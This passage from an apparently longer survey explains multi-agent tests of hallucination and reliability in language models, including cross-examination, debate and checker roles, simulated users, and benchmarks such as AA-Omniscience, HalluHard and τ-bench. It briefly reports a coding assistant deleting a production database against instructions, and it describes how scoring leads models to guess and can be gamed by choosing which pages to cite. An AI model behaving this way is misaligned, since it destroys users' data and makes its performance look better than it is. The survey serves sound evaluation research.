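# Multi-agent tests of reliability and hallucination in language models

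## What counts as a hallucination or a reliability failure, and what do single-model tests measure?

Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to write answers, summaries and computer code. They write false statements, called hallucinations, as fluently as true ones. Most tests for hallucination give one model a fixed list of questions and compare its answers with an answer key. Multi-agent tests have several models interact. One model may question another, several may grade the same answer, or a team may divide up a task while the experimenter tracks what happens to a mistake. In this field, an agent is a language model with a role, a context (the text in its input) and the ability to send and receive messages, sometimes with tools such as a web browser or a database.

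*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability, including hallucination, was the most common concern about AI. It also cites incidents in which a New York City government chatbot gave businesses illegal advice and a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. Measuring what a model states, such as bad advice, requires different methods from measuring what it does, such as deleting a database.

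### False about the world, or false to the source

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as true but that is either false or unsupported by the source it was given. If a model writes that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1925, it makes a factuality error (the year was 1889). If an airline's database returns a fare of $420 and a model tells the customer $240, the model makes a faithfulness error, even if the correct fare is $240.

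If a guidebook wrongly gives a date as 1925, a summary that repeats the date is faithful to its source but false, while one that silently corrects it is true but unfaithful. The distinction between faithfulness and truth becomes important when agents pass messages, because one agent's source is often another agent's output, and an agent can faithfully repeat another's mistake.

Faithfulness errors also seem harder to spot than factual ones. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, built about 42,000 pairs of sound and corrupted samples. Some corrupted samples were factual passages with altered names, dates or details. Others were agent trajectories (step-by-step records of an agent's plans, tool calls and results) to which the researchers had added an invented premise, a made-up tool parameter or a misread result. They had 14 models look for the errors. The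 best model on the altered passages, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached about 84% accuracy. On the trajectories, no model did better than 72% in English or 65% in Chinese, on a balanced test where guessing would score about 50%. Models can check a trajectory only by reading it closely, whereas they can check a date from memory. The errors were synthetic, so these figures measure detection, not how often agents make such errors unprompted.

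### A wrong guess and an abstention

A model that does not know an answer can guess, or it can abstain by declining to answer or admitting that it does not know. Only a wrong guess is a hallucination, but plain accuracy scores wrong guesses and abstentions alike at zero. A guess with a one-in-five chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average and an abstention scores nothing, so a model trained for high scores should always guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) criticizes many current evaluations for this. Its own test of factual knowledge adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts a point for a wrong one, and gives zero for an abstention. Under this scoring, the same one-in-five guess loses 0.6 points on average, and guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

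Qiu and colleagues' detection scores follow the same rule on another scale, with 1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for "Uncertain". The break-even point of one half is a choice, and a doctor asking a model for a drug dose would presumably set it much higher.

### Anatomy of a single-model test

AA-Omniscience is a good example of a single-model test. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs it on each new model. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the model is asked 3,000 questions, once each, to answer in its own words without tools. The questions cover business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Each response is graded as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

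Marking requires an answer key, the set of reference answers, and something that compares the response with it. For multiple-choice tests a few lines of code can pick out the chosen letter. Free answers need a reader, and with thousands of them the reader is often a judge, a language model that grades other models' outputs. In HLE-Diamond, another test in the firm's suite, a model decides whether the given answer and the reference answer are equal. (How far to trust such judges, alone or in panels, is a large question of its own.)

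A fixed list of questions can also leak into training data, but this doesn't appear to have distorted scores on this test. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the current version, compares scores on public and private questions across 86 models. The two sets of scores correlate at 0.991, and the average gap is 0.2 points on a scale from −100 to 100.

### How often leading models guess

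The hallucination rate, the figure quoted from this test, is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct (incorrect, partly correct or not attempted). It excludes questions that the model got right. A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it failed to get right, not that half of all its answers were false.

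Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported in November 2026 that the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for its GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra.

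The table shows the rate beside other shares for four models. These figures are not a ranking of truthfulness. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so some missing figures were calculated by subtraction and are marked "about".

| Model | Correct, % of all questions | Wrong, % of all questions | Hallucination rate, % | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 48 | about 2 | 4 | 46 |
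| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58 | about 5 | 11 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | about 65 | about 17 | 50 | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 79 | about 12 | about 57 | 67 |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers. It answers more questions correctly, which leaves fewer in the rate's denominator, and it guesses on a larger share of those. A model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B comes close to this on the leaderboard, with the third-lowest rate, 8%, though it is much smaller than the Gemini models ranked above it. For someone who has already received an answer, the relevant measure is the share of given answers that are wrong. Excluding partial answers, this is about 13% for Fable 5.2 and 4% for Argon, on questions chosen for their difficulty.

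Hallucination rates also cannot be compared directly over time if the test changes. On the earlier version of its test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with both models given the same questions. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the questions that had become too easy, added new ones and repaired faulty ones, so later scores are not comparable with these. Rates from different tests are not comparable either, and a rate given without its test and denominator is close to meaningless. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, a few hours later, 2%. Neither figure can be compared with Artificial Analysis' 51% for the same model.

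Still, models have improved on this test. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly. A year later, the best model answers roughly four in five questions correctly and mostly guesses on the rest.

### Reliability is more than average accuracy

Reliability is the extent to which a system gives correct and consistent results across repeated runs, rewordings and changed conditions. A single pass through those 3,000 questions cannot measure it, because the model answers each question only once.

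If an agent succeeds on 90% of its runs, and the runs are independent, it has about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding on all of eight runs. Researchers call the chance that all k attempts succeed pass^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds pass@k. The same agent's pass@8 is almost 100%, so a vendor and a customer might reasonably prefer different measures.

This agent, with a 90% chance of success on every task, has the same average accuracy as one that always solves nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth. But the second agent succeeds eight times out of eight on 90% of tasks, and its user can learn which tasks not to give it. Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference as outcome consistency. For each task, they take the success rate p over repeated runs and compute (2p − 1)², then average over tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and 0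 if the agent solves it half the time. The first agent scores 0.64 overall and the second scores 1.

Consistency is one of four dimensions that they borrow from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and it also covers whether an agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time. Robustness is accuracy under altered conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when someone rewords its instructions scores 0.75. They apply the same ratio to tool failures and changes in data formats. Predictability concerns the agent's stated confidence. The agent should succeed on 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence (calibration), and it should be more confident when it succeeds than when it fails (discrimination). Safety, in their narrow sense, combines how often an agent breaks a constraint with how much harm the breach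 does. They keep it out of the overall score because an average would hide a rare catastrophe.

They applied the resulting twelve metrics to 15 models on two benchmarks: GAIA, which has 165 tasks requiring web browsing and multi-step reasoning, and τ-bench, where an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. They ran each task five times, then again with five paraphrases of the instructions, with random tool faults, and with altered formats. Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again, even with temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero on models that offered it. Smaller models were frequently as consistent as large ones, or more so. Agents handled tool faults better than reworded instructions. Calibration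 improved noticeably in recent models.

The study used one agent design per benchmark, and its newest models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than those in the table above, so the size of the gap may have changed. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26. The agents looked better calibrated on those 26 than on the full set, because an agent that is confident and right counts as overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

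### What a model does in company

Tests that repeat or reword a question still have the model work mostly alone. A knowledge test such as AA-Omniscience ends with the model's first answer. Nobody asks the model for its source or checks later whether its account stays consistent. Nobody contradicts it or gives it a colleague's draft containing a wrong figure, and it never has to rely on another agent for a fact it cannot look up. Gemini 4 Argon rarely guesses when it does not know the answer, but the 4% figure does not measure whether it would keep a correct answer after three other agents had called it wrong.

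In multi-agent tests, a peer is another agent whose answer or message the tested agent sees. In many experiments the peer is scripted and sends only what the experimenter wrote. In a debate, agents answer, read one another's answers and reasons, and answer again for one or more rounds.

Multi-agent tests use such interaction for two purposes. Some use agents to test another model. An agent may cross-examine the model, play a user who keeps the conversation going, or grade answers as a judge. Mistakes by these agents distort the tested model's score. For example, an examiner that overlooks a falsehood makes the model look more truthful than it is. Other tests measure the group itself. Agents pressure one another, debate, pool information or pass on a planted error, and the experimenter, who usually knows the right answer beforehand, records which errors appear and which persist.

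The same conversation between agents can be used to check an answer or to study the group, and the two uses are easily confused. Suppose three agents debate a question and agree on an answer. A researcher using the debate to check the answer may treat the agreement as evidence that it is true, but one studying the group must first compare the answer with a key, because two of the agents may have given in to a third that was wrong.

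## Can one model detect another's false claims by questioning it?

One way to test a claim is to question whoever made it and look for contradictions, as lawyers do with witnesses. *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to language models. One model, the examiner, questions another, the examinee, about a claim and then rules on whether the claim is true. The examiner has no reference answers or documents to consult. The method assumes that a false claim will conflict with other things the examinee says.

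### From an answer to a ruling

The examinee first answers a factual question with a statement, such as "The Greek god of marriage is Hera". The examiner writes a first set of questions about this claim, which the examinee answers one at a time. The examiner then asks follow-up questions until it has no more or reaches a limit of five turns. Finally, it must call the claim "correct" or "incorrect". Any other reply counts as a rejection of the claim.

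In the paper's example, the examiner asks who the Greek god of marriage is, who Zeus's wife is, whether Hera has any link to marriage, and whether other gods do. This time the examinee names Hymenaeus as the god of marriage and describes Hera as Zeus's wife and the goddess of marriage, childbirth and family. The examiner asks for more about Hymenaeus, gets a consistent answer, and concludes that the original claim is incorrect.

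Here the examiner exposed the inconsistency mainly through its first question, which repeated the original one and got a different answer. The ruling also depends on a distinction between a god and a goddess of marriage that a more lenient examiner might have ignored.

About 60% of the examinations that Cohen and colleagues read by hand included a rephrasing of the claim like this one. Others used indirect questions. To test the claim that Ben Affleck directed *The Town*, the examiner asked whether Affleck was known for directing any films. For a claim about which of the four children in the Narnia books is the second oldest, it asked for their ages and birth order.

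### What the examiner caught

Cohen and colleagues drew 1,000 questions each from LAMA and PopQA, which turn recorded facts into questions, from TriviaQA, and from Natural Questions, which consists of real user queries. GPT-3 and ChatGPT each examined their own claims, and ChatGPT also examined those of LLaMA-7B, a smaller model. The researchers compared each claim with the answer key and reviewed the apparent errors by hand.

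They report that the examiner caught over 70% of false claims (its recall), and that over 80% of the claims it rejected were false (its precision). These figures best describe results decided by a majority of three examinations of the same claim. Single examinations by GPT-3 caught 65% to 70% of false claims, with a precision between 71% and 82%. The table gives GPT-3's results on TriviaQA.

| Method | False claims caught, % | Rejected claims that were false, % |
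|---|---|---|
| Asking "Are you sure?" | 20 | 80 |
| Inviting the model to answer "I don't know" | 46 | 48 |
| Rejecting answers with low probability | 84 | 40 |
| One examination | 65 | 82 |
| Majority of three examinations | 72 | 83 |

Asking the model whether it was sure caught only 14% to 38% of false claims, depending on the model and question set. Rejecting answers that the model had assigned a low probability caught more false claims than cross-examination did, but most of the rejected claims were true.

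GPT-3 answered about 742 of every 1,000 TriviaQA questions correctly and made false claims on the other 258. At the rates in the table, examining each claim three times would catch about 186 of the false ones and wrongly reject about 38 true ones. Asking "Are you sure?" would catch about 51 of the false claims.

The benefit of the follow-up questions is less clear. Cohen and colleagues report that without them GPT-3's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) on Natural Questions fell from 78 to 68.3. But the 78 comes from three examinations, and a single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5. If the version without follow-ups also ran only once, as its scores suggest, follow-ups added at most about four points on any of the four question sets with GPT-3, and most of the gain would have come from repeating the examination.

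The examiners also gave no clear ruling in 9% to 15% of cases. Counting these cases as rejections catches more false claims but also rejects more true ones.

### When a false belief is coherent

In one examination, the examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices. When the examiner asked how many it has, the examinee again answered eight and added that three edges meet at each. An octahedron has six vertices, and four edges meet at each. The examinee's answers were consistent with each other, but they described a cube.

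Cross-examination usually seems to fail when the examinee gives further false answers under questioning. Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations and found that the examinee had done this in about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim. They suggest that the model may hold a large set of false beliefs that support one another. The sample is small, however, with only 48 wrong rulings of any kind.

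A second experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers told GPT-3 and ChatGPT to make up false answers and then examined those answers. In single examinations on TriviaQA, GPT-3 rejected 98% of the claims it had invented, compared with 65% of its genuine mistakes. The gap was smaller on Natural Questions and PopQA, and slightly reversed on LAMA. A model that invents a wrong answer on request may well be able to give the right one under questioning, while a model that makes a genuine mistake may have no right answer to give. Testing an examiner on deliberately false answers can therefore overstate how well it detects genuine mistakes.

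A model can also contradict itself about a true claim. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes an audit in which chatbots wrote true and false statements about 1,000 films and 1,000 novels and later judged those same statements. None of the chatbots could always tell which of its own statements were true.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often models repeat the same mistake. They asked a model each question once at temperature zero and then 15 more times with some randomness. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

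They then tested semantic entropy, a method that samples several answers, groups them by meaning and treats a wide spread as a sign of error. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a random right one. Guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

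Repeating a question is a weaker test than cross-examination, because a model might give the same wrong answer 16 times and still contradict it when asked about something related. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes errors of this kind. Llama-3.1-8B could give each relevant fact about a scientist when asked for it separately, but fail a question that depended on those facts. Semantic entropy scored 0.52 on these errors, which is close to guessing. An examiner that asked for the separate facts might do better, but the paper only tested other detectors.

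### When the examiner shares the belief

If the examiner and examinee share an error, such as that octahedra have eight vertices, the examiner will find nothing wrong with the examinee's answers. This is a particular risk when one model plays both roles, as GPT-3 and ChatGPT each did. Cohen and colleagues chose this arrangement partly because it keeps the two sides' knowledge equal. When ChatGPT examined LLaMA-7B, it could have rejected some claims because it had learned the right answer, even if LLaMA never contradicted itself. Such rejections would help catch errors, but they would not be evidence that false claims produce contradictions.

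Using a different model does seem to help. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. They also trained a detector on a model's internal activations. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, adding the activations of Llama-3.1-70B as it read the same answers raised the detector's AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.83 to 0.88. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) found that methods using one model's consistency were already close to their best possible performance, and that comparing its answers with a second model's improved detection further. Models do share some errors, though, which limits how much a second model or a panel of judges can add.

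### Checking an answer claim by claim

Another approach breaks a long answer into separate claims and has agents check each one against documents. Unsupported claims remain common even when the answering model is given the source. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% on the company Vectara's summarization leaderboard for the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI as of October 2026.

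*Towards Detecting LLMs Hallucination via Markov Chain-based Multi-agent Debate Framework* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind. ChatGPT extracted the claims, searched for evidence and gave a first verdict on each. Three agents then discussed each verdict. A Trust agent tended to agree with the previous opinion, a Skeptic looked for faults in it, and a Leader weighed the two.

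The Skeptic spoke first in the next round if the last verdict was "true", and the Trust agent did if it was "false". The discussion ended when all three agents agreed or reached the round limit. The name refers to Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one, though here the verdict determined the next state without any randomness.

The gains were modest. In one test, the system judged 77.7% of claims correctly, compared with 75.5% when ChatGPT checked its own work. It judged 72% of whole responses correctly, compared with 64% for the best earlier method, but with only 50 responses, that is a difference of four responses. The system also rejected some true claims, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the rule that sends claims judged true to the Skeptic. Accuracy fell when they required at least three rounds.

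### Hiding the answer from the checker

Each agent in that system read the previous agent's opinion before giving its own. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MARCH* that this sort of exposure causes confirmation bias, so a verifier that sees the finished answer tends to repeat any errors in it. They therefore hide the answer from the verifier.

One model plays three roles. The Solver answers a question using retrieved documents. The Proposer turns each important number in the Solver's answer into a question. The Checker receives these questions and the documents, but not the Solver's answer or its numbers. If the Solver wrote that 89% of patients with a form of parkinsonism found in Guadeloupe had cortical myoclonus (a type of muscle jerk), the Checker has to find the percentage in the documents.

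The comparison is also used to train the model. The reward is 0 if every number in an answer matches the Checker's and −1 otherwise. The Checker answers each question several times, and the majority answer is used to reduce the effect of chance mistakes. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, then updates the shared model on both the Solver's and the Checker's outputs, so it learns to write and check at the same time. Training needs questions and documents but no answer key. Li and colleagues used 4,721 biomedical questions in one version and 9,000 general questions in another.

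Both versions of the training raised Llama-3.1-8B's average share of answers consistent with their sources from 55% to about 75% on two benchmarks, RAGTruth and FaithBench. On a third, FACTS Grounding, the score rose from 57% to 80% with general training and to 85% with biomedical training. Across a wider set of tests, the all-or-nothing reward averaged 61%, compared with 55% for a penalty proportional to the share of wrong numbers. Qwen3-8B, a model from another family, improved from 57% to 68% on that wider set.

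These gains are large but probably slightly inflated, because the researchers reported the training checkpoint with the best average on the same benchmarks. Their comparisons vary the reward, the starting model and the roles trained, but not whether the Checker can see the answer. The results therefore show that the whole procedure works, but not how much hiding the answer contributes.

The Proposer's questions can also pass the Solver's assumptions to the Checker, even when the Solver's answer is hidden. In the parkinsonism example, the Solver wrote that 52–59% of patients had hallucinations as a symptom. The documents gave 52% for one group of patients and 59% for another. The Proposer asked for the lower and upper ends of the range, and the Checker supplied 52 and 59. The questions assumed, as the Solver had, that the two figures formed a range for a single group.

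The Checker never assessed the answer's claims that contained no numbers, such as the claim that the patients' symptoms resist the drug levodopa. Each additional question is also another chance to fail, so the reward favours asking fewer, and the average number of questions fell during training. Telling the Proposer to write at least three questions largely stopped the decline, but that minimum helps little when an answer contains twenty claims.

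### Separate roles or repeated votes

Running several agents takes more computation than running one, so a fair comparison should give a single model a similar amount. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on 300 real-world claims, with the same evidence for every method. In its "Tribunal", two agents submit quotations for or against a claim. An auditor then reads each quotation without knowing which side it was meant to support. Code accepts the quotation only if the auditor's reading matches the intended one, and derives a verdict from the accepted quotations.

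A single judge with 9 billion parameters was right on 186 claims. Asking it five times and taking the majority verdict raised this to 196. Using the Tribunal's verdict when it reached one, and the single judge's otherwise, gave 195 with a similar amount of compute. On its own, the Tribunal was right on only 153 to 164 claims, because it abstained on almost half of all the claims.

Using a different auditor did not help either. Between 77% and 81% of the Tribunal's verdicts were correct whether the auditor was larger or came from another model family, and its errors were no more independent of the single judge's than before. The finding that Llama shares few of Qwen's persistent errors concerned facts recalled from memory, where models have different gaps. Here all the models read the same passages, and a confusing passage may mislead them in the same way.

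### Interrogating newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2023 cross-examination experiment on current models. Recent work has mostly used questioning for related purposes. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) starts from a model's explanation of its answer to a multiple-choice question. It generates yes-or-no questions and the replies that would fit the explanation, then looks for mismatches with the model's actual replies. *Cross-Examination Framework* (2026) uses questions to test whether a generated text preserves the information in its source. It uses ten questions per document, and the mismatches it found correlated strongly with errors marked by experts.

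*PICon* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) is the recent study closest to an interrogation. It tested agents that play invented or real people. Researchers sometimes use such agents in place of human participants. GPT-5 asked each agent 10 background questions, then 40 more that built on its replies, and finally repeated the background questions. Other agents extracted checkable facts, compared them with web search results and scored the contradictions. In an illustration of the method, an agent playing a Berkeley professor gives its birth year first as 1983 and later as 1967, and reports two children in the first round but none in the last.

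Kim and colleagues also interviewed 63 people in the same way. None of the eight groups of agents, five of which ran on Gemini 3 Flash, matched the humans' overall consistency. The scoring penalized evasive replies, so an agent could not do well by refusing to answer. Long questioning therefore still exposes contradictions in recent models. But an invented biography has few facts behind it, and a model's beliefs about chemistry or Greek mythology may be much more consistent.

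Cross-examination may catch a smaller share of errors in newer models. If inconsistent errors disappear as models grow but self-consistent ones persist, a larger share of the remaining errors will be hard to expose. Models that abstain when unsure will also avoid many of the guesses that questioning catches most easily. But a current examiner should be much better than GPT-3 at spotting subtle contradictions.

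Precision will also fall as the examinee improves, unless the examiner improves too, because detection scores depend on the share of claims that are false. In *SelfCheckAgent*, Muhammed, Rabby and Auer (2025) report that GPT-4o scored 95 at detecting wrong answers to competition mathematics problems and 31 at recognizing right ones. But about 86% of the answers were wrong, so a random detector would score about 86 and 14 on their measure, the area under the precision-recall curve.

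Cross-examination produces a larger share of mistaken rejections when the model being questioned is rarely wrong. Suppose an examiner catches 72% of false claims and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones, as GPT-3 did on TriviaQA with three examinations. If the model it questions is wrong on only 5% of questions, then among 1,000 claims the examiner will reject about 36 false ones and 48 true ones, so more than half of its rejections will be mistakes.

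## What errors appear when a simulated user keeps the conversation going?

An ordinary user asks the model for more, such as a second legal precedent, the dose for a child or a fix for an error message, whereas a cross-examiner tests a claim the model has already made. Each of the user's questions depends on the previous answer, so researchers can't write them all in advance and usually have a second language model play the user. The tested model has to make new claims while its earlier ones, right or wrong, remain in its context.

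Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, built a test of this kind from 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, published research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. One question is how survival analysis handles censored observations (cases whose outcome is not yet known). After each of the tested model's first two answers, the user model reads the conversation and writes a follow-up that isn't meant to mislead, so each conversation contains three answers. In the legal conversations, its instructions are to write the question that a practitioner or student might naturally ask next.

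### Checking claims against their citations

Because new questions have no answer key, Fan and colleagues told the tested models to cite a source for each factual claim so that a judge could check it. One model extracts the claims that carry a citation. The judge then searches the web in up to five rounds, opens full texts, including PDFs, and decides whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model wrote that the benchmark SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the right paper, but according to that paper, the questions must have answers that do not change over time.

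Code rarely comes with citations, so the judge reads the whole coding response and fails it if even one package, function or argument does not exist.

The researchers used all 200 coding questions. To limit costs, they used 100 opening questions in each of the other three domains and checked five claims per answer, for at most 1,500 claims per model and domain. The table shows the percentage of claims that failed, or of responses for coding, rounded to whole numbers.

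| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 53 | 91 | 93 | 50 | 72 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46 | 79 | 73 | 37 | 59 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 34 | 75 | 74 | 32 | 54 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 36 | 53 | 49 | 16 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 84 | 86 | 32 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45 | 84 | 86 | 26 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33 | 30 | 29 | 29 | 30 |

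Most of the errors behind the 84% rate are faithfulness errors, so the rate is not the share of the model's claims about research that were false. The standard is also strict. In the legal domain, a citation fails if its year or page number is wrong, and a description fails if the source supports only part of it. Half of the research questions came from papers with 5 to 30 citations, and a model without web search has to recall these papers in detail.

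The judge is reasonably accurate. Two postgraduates annotated about 120 claims from ten research answers, and the judge's verdicts matched their consensus on 97% of the references and 88% of the content. The annotators agreed with each other on about 93% of each. The sample is small and covers a single domain, so the large gaps between models are more trustworthy than the exact rates.

All these models date from the second half of 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced them. Rates were already falling quickly. GPT-5.2, released four months after GPT-5, had an average rate 13 percentage points lower when both ran without reasoning. Reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions, but increasing the effort didn't consistently lower it further. The rate was 46% without reasoning, 29% at low effort, 34% at medium and 26% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about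 45% at every effort setting, though it made more claims as effort rose.

### Do early errors cause later ones?

In the legal, research and medical conversations, hallucination rates rose from one answer to the next. Fan and colleagues think that models build on their own earlier mistakes. As evidence, they counted how many of the wrong references in a model's first answer in the research conversations reappeared in a later answer. GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of 166, or about 20%. GPT-5 repeated 16 of 299, and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256.

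Some errors persist, but for most models direct repetition is too rare to account for much of the later error. An early mistake can lead to later errors without being repeated, for instance if the user asks for details of a court case that the model invented. But errors could also increase simply because the user model is prompted to ask specific questions, which are harder to answer from memory. Correcting the first answer and then asking the same follow-up would separate the two explanations.

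In the coding conversations, by contrast, later answers contained fewer hallucinations. Fan and colleagues noticed that these conversations start with a broad request to build something and narrow to a single function or an unusual case, which leaves less room for invention. This suggests that whether a conversation narrows affects hallucination at least as much as how long it runs.

The simulated user's follow-up questions depend on the model's answers, so two models face different questions from the second turn onwards. A model that gives a vague first answer might get an easier follow-up than one that cites six cases. This makes comparisons between models less exact than with a fixed list of questions, but the test is closer to real use.

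### What web search fixes

With web search, language models can nearly solve some older tests. GPT-5-thinking, for example, answers 95% of SimpleQA's short factual questions correctly. In HalluHard's conversations, search halved the average hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by about 16 percentage points for GPT-5.2 with reasoning, but both models still failed on about a third of the items the judge checked.

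Fan and colleagues' separate counts for the research questions explain why. With search, the share of GPT-5.2's claims that had a faulty reference fell from 28% to 6%, while the share whose content the source did not support fell only from 74% to 52%. Overall, 52.6% of its claims with search failed, and only 6.4% had a faulty reference. At least 46 in every 100 claims therefore cited a real, correctly identified paper that did not fully support them, an error readers would miss if they checked only that the paper exists.

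The remaining problem is partly that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the tested models could not open from the links they found. Claude cited encyclopedic sources more often than GPT, which cited more research papers, and this probably explains part of Claude's lead. A model can lower its score by citing pages that are easier to read, even if they are not better evidence.

The rate rose with search in two cases, from 25.7% to 29.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding and from 33.5% to 35.6% for GPT-5.2 on legal questions. Neither increase is good evidence that search raises the rate. With 600 coding responses per configuration, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.5 points if all responses were independent, and it is probably larger because responses from the same conversation are not. The legal difference could also be due to chance.

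### Traps in clinical conversations

A test can also use a prewritten conversation instead of a live user. *MHB* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from realistic medical conversations in OpenAI's HealthBench. A language model rewrites both sides of each conversation to plant an error, then adds a final user question as bait. The tested model writes only the next reply.

In one example, a user reports severe chest pain and sweating. In the original conversation, the assistant says this could be a heart attack and tells the user to call emergency services. In the altered version, the assistant blames stress or fatigue and suggests resting at home, and the user asks how best to rest. To answer safely, the tested model has to contradict advice that appears to be its own.

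A second part of the test uses written case reports. One report on a patient with cancer is followed by a question about the tumour's "CRHI", an index that does not exist, and how it should guide treatment. Sixty licensed physicians reviewed the 20,288 grading criteria, which cover 4,695 samples across both parts.

Hallucination rates ranged from 29.1% for the best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, to 59.0% for the worst. The rate is the share of criteria that a reply fails, so a reply that meets two of three criteria scores 0.33. One criterion for the tumour question requires a discussion of the patient's kidney function. A reply that correctly rejects the invented index but leaves out kidney function therefore gets a higher rate, even if it contains nothing false. Because the percentages include such omissions, they can't be compared with HalluHard's.

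All the models that Lu and colleagues tested struggled with invented medical data and non-existent guidelines. This seems to conflict with a side experiment by Fan and colleagues, who asked short, standalone questions about artworks and research papers, some obscure and some invented. Models tended to abstain on the invented items and guess about the obscure ones, perhaps because only real items leave a trace in the training data. The studies used different models and subjects, but the setting may also matter. A consultation that treats a guideline as established gives a model good reason to assume that the guideline exists, while a standalone question about an unknown paper gives it little reason to assume that the paper does.

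With a fixed conversation, every model receives the same words and the simulated user cannot go off script during the test. But the model being tested did not make the planted mistake itself. Claude 4 Sonnet might never have told a patient with chest pain to rest at home, and its score does not measure how often it would.

### Completing the same task every time

τ-bench, which the company Sierra released in 2024, tests how agents handle requests such as changing a flight or returning a pair of shoes in simulated airline and retail settings. The agent has a written company policy and tools that read and change a database. The simulated customer, another language model, has private instructions about who it is, what it wants and what it would accept instead. The agent learns these details only by talking to the customer.

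When the conversation ends, code compares the database with the state a correct solution would have produced. For some tasks it also checks that the agent gave the customer certain information. An agent that refunds the wrong card therefore fails, even if it was polite and accurate throughout the conversation. A successor, τ²-bench, adds a telecoms setting in which the customer has tools too. For example, the agent cannot switch off a phone's airplane mode itself, so it may have to talk the customer through doing so.

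τ-bench measures reliability by pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed. If an agent succeeds on c of n runs, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k successful runs divided by the number of ways to choose any k runs:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over tasks.

Suppose an agent succeeds on six of eight runs. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight, and 15 of them contain only successes, so pass^4 is about 0.21. Raising the success rate of 0.75 to the fourth power gives 0.32. This method overestimates pass^4 on average when the rate comes from so few runs.

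In the original 2024 experiments, GPT-4o solved fewer than half of the tasks on a single run, and its pass^8 on retail tasks was below 25%. Models have become much more accurate since then, but Rabanser and colleagues found that their reliability on the airline tasks has improved more slowly.

### True statements in the wrong order

τ-bench checks the final result of a conversation. An agent can also reach a point where it is plainly following the wrong procedure, and a company would want to know at that moment. Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026), in *DIALFORK*, call this failure procedural hallucination. An agent might skip a required step, repeat one or pursue a different goal, even if each sentence it writes is true. By the usual definition, this is a failure of reliability, and it becomes a hallucination only if the agent also states something false, such as "Your viewing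 is booked!" when it has booked nothing.

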